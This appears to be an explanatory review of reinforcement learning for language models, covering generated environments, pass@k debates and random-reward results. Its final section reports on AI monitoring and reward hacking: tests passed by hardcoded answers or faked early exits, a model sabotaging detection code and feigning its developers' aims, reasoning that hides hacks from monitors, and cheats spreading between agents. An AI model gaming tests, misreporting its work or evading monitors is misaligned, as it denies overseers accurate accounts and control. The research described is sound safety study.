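In one of these tasks, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The budget for meals and tickets on the second day depends on the price of the hotel. A plan that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to check.

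To make such a task, the agent starts with a category, such as travel planning, stores information from the web in a database, and writes tools for searching it. It then writes a simple problem, a program that solves it using only those tools, and another program that checks the solution. If the check fails, the agent corrects the programs. Then it makes the problem harder and repeats the process. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

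The tasks were challenging. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%. RL on these generated tasks alone improved performance on three outside tests of tool use, while RL on only search and coding did not. This is good evidence that artificial environments can teach skills that transfer, at least to similar tests.

By September 2026, DeepSeek was training a model to make better tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and have no serious flaws. For coding tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in a project and designs the problem, and another sets up the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several others attempt the task, an inspector reviews their work, and a repair agent fixes any faults. DeepSeek credits essentially all of this model's post-training gains to better data and environments,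 since it left the training algorithm almost unchanged.

People still provide much of the raw material. DeepSeek's employees and partners supply records of their work with the model, including its failures. Other coding tasks start from public GitHub projects that have enough stars, which users give to projects they like. These stars serve as human judgements of quality, although users don't give them to label training data.

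Other developers use similar methods. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes adding bugs to existing software and keeping those that existing tests detect. *Agent World Model* (2026) introduces an open system that generated 1,000 environments for everyday activities such as shopping, finance and travel. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for the semiconductor industry, a program generated environments from expert-reviewed work scenarios.

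| Human input | Early experience | Self-play SWE-RL | DeepSeek-V3.2's generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The text behind Llama and Qwen | The text behind Code World Model | The text behind DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Tasks | Tasks from existing tests | Instructions for creating bugs | Task categories and instructions |
| Reasoning traces | Demonstrations, some by people and some by models | None during self-play | None during RL on these tasks |
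| Answers or checkers | Rewards and answers that selected some demonstrations | Programmers' tests and rules for valid bugs | Rules for accepting a task, with checkers written by a model |
| Preference judgements | None | None | None for these tasks |
| Environments | Eight existing environments | Real software in prepared containers | A workspace with search and web data |

### Learning during a single task

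Agents can also learn from an environment without changes to their weights. ByteDance measured this in July 2026 with *EdgeBench*, a set of 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. The agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns scores or comments. Its memory consists of its context and the files it saves.

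ByteDance's researchers ran five models for about 38,000 hours in total and tracked each agent's best score so far. Averaged over all the tasks, the scores followed a log-sigmoid curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β determines how sharply the score rises. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five, scored 39.0 out of 100 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4 and 49.8 after 8. The first doubling of time added 6.7 points and the second added 4.1.

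The curve fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be exact. But averages of many rising scores tend to be smooth, and three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. Progress on a single task often came in sudden jumps after long periods without improvement. The curve is more useful for forecasting average scores. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted those over the remaining 5.5 hours to within about a point.

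A best score can also rise by luck, since more attempts bring more chances to succeed. The researchers tested this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate 2-hour runs. Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in the continuous run and 36.1 with the restarts, so the agent did learn from its earlier work on the task. Increasing the context from 200,000 to 1 million tokens also raised the final score by 4.4 points on 42 tasks.

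ByteDance also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It defines learning speed as the number of points gained in two hours on 18 tasks where the models had similar first scores. This speed rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. However, the trend is based on a few leading models and a small set of tasks, and it can't continue indefinitely on the same tasks because scores are capped at 100.

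### Useful information that agents ignore

An agent can learn from its surroundings only if it acts on what it finds. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed complete solutions in agents' environments to test whether the agents would use them. On two tests, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the help page listed a command that returned the solution.

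On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.5% of attempts and used the command in 0.5%.

Some of the low rates may arise because using a planted solution can look like cheating, which developers train models to avoid. But the rates also changed with conditions that have little to do with honesty. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. On software problems, agents with only a basic command line used the solution about twice as often as agents that also had an editing tool. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a familiar tool start using it before examining their surroundings.

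The weights stayed fixed in these comparisons. In another experiment, the researchers changed them by fine-tuning a model from the company Cohere on either AppWorld tasks or a broader range of command-line tasks. They then tested both versions on AppWorld with the solutions in place:

| Fine-tuning data | Used the solution at least once in 10 attempts | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts |
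|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld tasks | 26.9% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Broader command-line tasks | 41.5% | 34.5% | 69.0% |

Narrow training made the agent more reliable but less likely to try something different. Developers who generate thousands of similar environments risk the same loss of variety, and they may not notice it because an agent can score higher on a single attempt while trying fewer approaches.

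Instructions to explore before acting raised success by an average of 2.6 points on the original tests, which had no planted solutions. Researchers can also train agents to explore. *Self-Generated World Knowledge* describes a method that rewards an agent for gathering knowledge about an environment, according to how much that knowledge improves its success on tasks. This training changes the agent's weights, and afterwards the agent explores without outside guidance. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by about 20% on two web-browsing tests. Nobody had to write example notes for the model to copy, but the reward still required tasks where success could be measured.

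## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what human text taught?

During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model may have learned to solve problems that its base model could not, or RL may have made correct solutions more frequent on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. Which explanation is right determines how far experience can replace human priors. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, what a model learned from human text still limits what it can solve, however long it trains.

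### Pass@k

To tell the two apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. If RL raises the success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises to 80% and pass@256 hardly changes. A model that can never solve the problem scores 0 at any k.

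Benchmark scores are averages over many problems, so very different models can have the same pass@1. One model might solve every problem 2% of the time, and another might solve half of them 4% of the time and the rest never. Both have a pass@1 of 2%, but the first has a pass@256 of 99% and the second has a pass@256 of 50%.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

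$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n, without putting any back, are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252, or 22%, so the estimate is 78%. Putting the measured success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the simpler formula consistently underestimates pass@k, while the longer one is right on average.

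### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also tested models for coding and for mathematics problems with pictures.

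The RL-trained models did better when given one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others.

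| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, yet the model solved slightly fewer of them in 256 attempts than before RL. The early losses are small, however, and in a comparison of six RL algorithms, three finished marginally above the base model on new problems in 256 attempts. The evidence that RL added little ability here is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always removes some.

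On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored well above its base model at both small and large k. So the test can detect new ability, though in this case the ability came from a stronger model.

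Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play. There are so many possible text responses that an untrained language model would almost never find a correct one. RLVR therefore has to start from a pretrained model, and the pretraining also influences which responses the model tries. Yue and colleagues suggest that agents that interact with an environment over many turns might make more progress, and they cite Silver and Sutton's "era of experience".

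### Lucky guesses and lost solutions

One objection is that a base model might win at large k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer at least once.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL version to 23 of 25. On AIME, after the researchers removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of 6 and the RL version to 4 of 6. The AIME sample is tiny, but the coding results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck.

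A better objection is that average pass@k could fall even if a model had gained new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that developers often sample eight rollouts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's responses less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems.

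Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed all 256 attempts at a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

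Chen and colleagues' experiment on training data is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Standard RLVR makes poor use of such problems because it has no successful trace to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so training could still push the model away from failed approaches.

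The lost solutions matter in practice. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and a verifier help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, which are the ones it can stop solving after RLVR.

Training may also have been too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, reports that a model trained for longer on more varied tasks solved problems that the base model never solved, even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that longer training lowered pass@256, but they trained on only one kind of problem, which pretraining covers well.

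### Improvement from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) that a model could improve even when its rewards were unrelated to whether its answers were correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also brought large gains. The same rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

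Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so any improvement must have come from the model or the prompt. Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often wrote a computer program as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its answers were more often correct when it did this, and training with random rewards raised the frequency of the habit from 65% to over 90%.

They traced the effect to GRPO's clip function, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down. But once it has moved past a limit, clipping blocks any push further away, so the average push is back towards its starting value. If a token starts at 0.85 and can change by up to 20%, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so the average push is upwards, and tokens the model already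 favours become more likely.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of a MATH problem:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| Gave the correct answer anyway | 53.6% | 2.4% |

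Qwen completed none of the problems on a test released after the model, and answered 2% correctly. The researchers then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. With correct rewards, Qwen's average score passed the original model's best of 16 attempts. This suggests that its ability improved, though 16 attempts is a weak test. Llama's average score did not pass its original model's best of 16.

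Wu and colleagues also found that the usual chat template lowered the Qwen base model's scores. Much of the model's apparent gain from RL only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that it is not, and the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. The review still considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that prompt wording matters too. When models were trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came first.

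The size of the effect matters more to the argument about experience than the disagreement over its cause. A 20-point rise on a familiar benchmark can come entirely from what the model learned before reinforcement learning, so it is poor evidence that the model learned from its results. Many early RLVR experiments used Qwen models and these benchmarks.

### Habits that a base model needs

Qwen and Llama also differ when trained with accurate rewards. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* traces their gap on the number game Countdown to four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. If the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target is 24, a player could work backwards from 24 = 3 × 8, set the subgoal of making 8 from 2, 4 and 6, find 4 + 6 − 2, and check the result. If no combination made 8, the player would backtrack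 and try 24 = 4 × 6.

Llama benefited from RL once it had been fine-tuned on examples of the four reasoning habits, which is good evidence that the habits cause the improvement. RL therefore depended on habits that had to come from pretraining or from examples. These habits suit a puzzle with a clear target, but writing or game play may need others.

### Controlled pretraining

Nobody outside a company knows exactly what text its commercial model was pretrained on, so a solution that looks new may already have been in that text. Some researchers have therefore generated their own text and trained small models on it from scratch.

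Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems. Pretraining covered problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and RL then used problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

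On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, just as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The best gain was 42%. Practice problems that were too easy or far too hard didn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that a model fails on one attempt but solves at least once in many.

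They then varied what pretraining covered. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or about teachers in a school. Pretraining included one setting at every level of difficulty, and the other only in problems with two operations. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL could not extend the model's skill to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

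Mid-training, the phase between pretraining and RL, also helped. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the computation for mid-training and a little for RL gave the best pass@1 on slightly harder problems, while the hardest ones needed more RL. Since mid-training teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions, these results support keeping some reasoning traces, though a program wrote the ones in this study.

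Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied what a model learns when it goes beyond its base model. Their model applied rules that shorten a string of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". Applying both turns "bae" into "bc" and then "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and the harder strings needed more steps than would fit.

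The base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps into shortcuts that nobody had shown it, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused them on new problems.

Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, as in STaR, improved it faster at first, but the gains levelled off. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so some successful attempts contained invalid steps, and fine-tuning taught the model those too. GRPO also compares successes with failures, which makes steps that are common in failures less likely.

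The model learned the shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining data contained runs of several reductions. Scattering the same proportion of reductions among other steps did not work.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, after fine-tuning it on single steps. At four levels of difficulty, each with 40 circuits too long to solve one step at a time, RL enabled it to solve 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. It also simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in 7 of 9 cases, although no training example had demonstrated or required that shortcut. (Y exclusive-or Y is always false, so it can be dropped.)

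The length limit makes these results look somewhat stronger than they are. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved many of the problems one step at a time. RL added a shorter method built from known steps, which is a real skill but a modest discovery.

### Forgetting easy problems while learning hard ones

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent attempt to reconcile the two sides. It divided MATH problems by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each group, leaving out problems that even a trained model never solved. The table gives pass@128 on three tests.

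| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Hard problems were the only training data that didn't clearly reduce what the model could solve, and the gains were small. The researchers then extended this training from 512 to 2,048 steps. Overall pass@128 fell as the model forgot how to solve easier problems, but it rose steadily on problems the original model had never solved.

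This would explain why *ProRL* and Yue and colleagues reached opposite conclusions. On unfamiliar tasks, a base model solves few problems before training, so it has few solutions to lose and the score mostly reflects new ones. On ordinary mathematics tests, it already solves most problems within 128 attempts, so the solutions it loses in training can hide the new ones in the score.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that RL usually keeps a model close to its pretrained state. They approximated each trained model by a straight-line extrapolation from its starting point. For RL, the approximation was nearly exact, with a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13, compared with 13 to 18 for supervised fine-tuning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise reports that RLVR changed a model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

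The newest evidence therefore suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on familiar mathematics and coding problems, as Yue and colleagues argue. But it also suggests that their critics are right about tasks slightly beyond the base model's reach, which RLVR can teach a model to solve if pretraining has taught the component skills and training concentrates on difficult problems. A reliable check on the answers also seems to matter, since Qi and colleagues found that training a model on its own judgements did not reliably teach it to solve much harder puzzles.

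Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 show that much larger models can go well beyond known solutions, but their developers have not disclosed enough to determine how much of this ability came from RL and how much from pretraining.

In the controlled experiments, pretraining had to contain only the simple steps for solving hard problems, not complete solutions, and even those steps could be rare. Human text may therefore limit an RL-trained model much less than Yue and colleagues suggested, but none of these experiments shows RL supplying a basic skill that pretraining had left out. An agent trained without any human text, as Silver plans, would have to learn those skills from experience too.

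## Effects on oversight: readable reasoning and reward hacking

Besides showing how to reach an answer, a human-written solution can teach a model to reason in language people can follow and to do the task as intended. A reward for correct answers guarantees neither, so developers who stop using human reasoning traces may find it harder to see how a model works and whether it did what they wanted.

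### Keeping the reasoning in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* traces R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to the base model, which was pretrained on text in many languages, especially those two. RL did not correct the mixing because the reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

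If 900 of the 1,000 words in a trace for an English question are English, the extra reward is 0.9. If half are Chinese, it is 0.5. The extra reward affects training even on questions that the model always answers correctly. All 16 attempts at such a question would otherwise get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO. The extra reward gives an advantage to the attempts that keep to English.

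DeepSeek accepted the slight loss of performance that this reward caused because people prefer reasoning they can read. The loss is consistent with Silver and Sutton's doubts about human language as a medium for reasoning, though a small effect in one small model is weak evidence. The reward also does nothing to make the reasoning honest, since a trace can be entirely in English and still leave out whatever determined the answer.

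### Why developers read the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues that when a model reasons in human language, people have a rare chance to spot an intent to misbehave. It warns that this chance may not last, and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed anyway.

The reader is often another language model, called a monitor, which checks an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. A system's monitorability is how well a monitor can detect its undesirable behavior. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with the actions alone. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

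### Changes that come from pretraining

A chain of thought is less useful to a monitor if the model can solve the problem without writing one. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

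A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining maximises the average log-probability in this formula, so developers aim for a lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the same relationship.

Some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes a token.

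The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well models can solve problems without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in December 2026. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the test did not measure how often models leave out written reasoning in normal use.

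These findings suggest that human text does not always keep a model's reasoning readable. Pretraining on human text gives a model the language it reasons in, but better pretraining also reduces the model's need to write its reasoning down.

### Changes that come from reinforcement learning

RL has had mixed effects on how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Researchers usually test this control with harmless instructions, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 such tasks. No leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time. RL on mathematics problems cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score more than tenfold, which is good for monitoring.

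OpenAI's November study instead found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the March figure comes from one small model trained on one subject. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also argues that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor without being designed to. The effect probably depends on the tasks and the reward.

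Rewarding the reasoning itself seems to do more harm than RL on answers alone. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google examined a small training run in which the reasoning text affected the reward. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

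This suggests that developers should keep the reasoning out of the reward where they can. DeepSeek based R1's helpfulness reward only on the final summary, but its safety reward also covered the reasoning. OpenAI has committed to not directly optimising the chains of thought of its leading models.

Even with that commitment, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

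Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which in its standard form is

$$I(c;y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is the question, c the chain of thought and y the output. If a response has a probability of 0.2 given only the question and 0.8 given the reasoning as well, it contributes log 4, or about 1.39. If the reasoning makes no difference to the probability, it contributes nothing. The method needs no human labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models without such damage, it also helped monitors predict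 unsafe responses.

### Passing a test without solving the task

Lambert's example of a verifier for code checked whether a function gave 55 as the tenth Fibonacci number. If that were the only test, this program would pass:

```python
def fibonacci(n):
    if n == 10:
        return 55
    return 0
```

The shortcut program doesn't calculate Fibonacci numbers. A human-written solution would show the model how to add the previous two numbers, but RLVR gives the shortcut the same reward as a correct program. The shortcut can also have a large effect on training. If it is the only one of 16 attempts to pass, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, the same as a correct program would get if it were the only one to pass.

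Developers can repair this verifier by adding a test for the twentieth value, which would catch the program above but not a longer one with two stored answers. Choosing inputs at random and comparing the results with a trusted program's would make storing answers much harder than doing the calculation. One repair makes the scoring more accurate for every later attempt, whereas developers have to find and correct a mistake in a collection of human solutions separately each time it appears.

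But somebody has to notice the problem first. Cursor's developers saw that their agent was issuing invalid commands and changed its reward. Silver and Sutton's correctable reward also relies on people intervening in this way, and Byrnes objects that a sufficiently capable agent could stop them.

Human data also has faults. DeepSeek's researchers argue that human reasoning traces introduce cognitive biases, and a model trained to imitate people learns their mistakes as well as their methods. People can also misjudge a model's output, as the evaluators in Lee and colleagues' experiment may have done by favouring longer summaries. Human data and verifiers are therefore both imperfect sources of training, and verifiers have the greatest advantage where developers can state precisely what counts as success.

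### When learned cheating spreads to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, examines whether learning to cheat on programming tasks affects how a model behaves elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on coding environments Anthropic had used, where such cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made it look as if all the tests had passed.

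The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks.

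Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training helped too. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that the instruction weakens this association. If so, what the model learned from human writing helped cheating lead to other misbehaviour.

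The researchers made cheating more likely by supplying the information and choosing vulnerable environments, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a faulty verifier can affect a model's behavior beyond the tasks it scores.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another while their weights stay fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test and instructions not to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it.

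In the team experiments, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. The table combines figures from the paper with some from Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
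| In teams of 4 or 16, first round, before any teammate's work was available | 33% |
| After seeing only legitimate work by teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After a reviewer had rejected almost every cheat | 34% |

Vaid traced the first-round result to a single sentence telling teams that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. That sentence also made agents cheat when they had no teammates, so the result does not appear to be an effect of working in a team. The contrast between 94% and 4% is better evidence that agents copy one another.

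In networks of 256 agents, a planted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 11% to 30% over several rounds, though warnings from honest agents limited the spread. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

In an informal test described in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) put an approved test hack into a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the hack. Mawer suggests that agents respond more to the rules for accepting work than to bad code they happen to find, which fits the effect of Vaid's single sentence.

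Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat, but 14% did, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). One agent found a flaw in the grader, and its method spread to other agents in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, so communication between agents also helped expose it.

These studies of agents at work don't show how training produced the tendency to cheat, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* offers some evidence. Every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training, including training for good behaviour, have a large influence on cheating.

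AISI's results also show why readable reasoning is not enough to catch cheating. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chains of thought, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI relied on an automated monitor that examined actions as well as reasoning, and people still reviewed the records by hand before AISI published any measurement of a model's capabilities.
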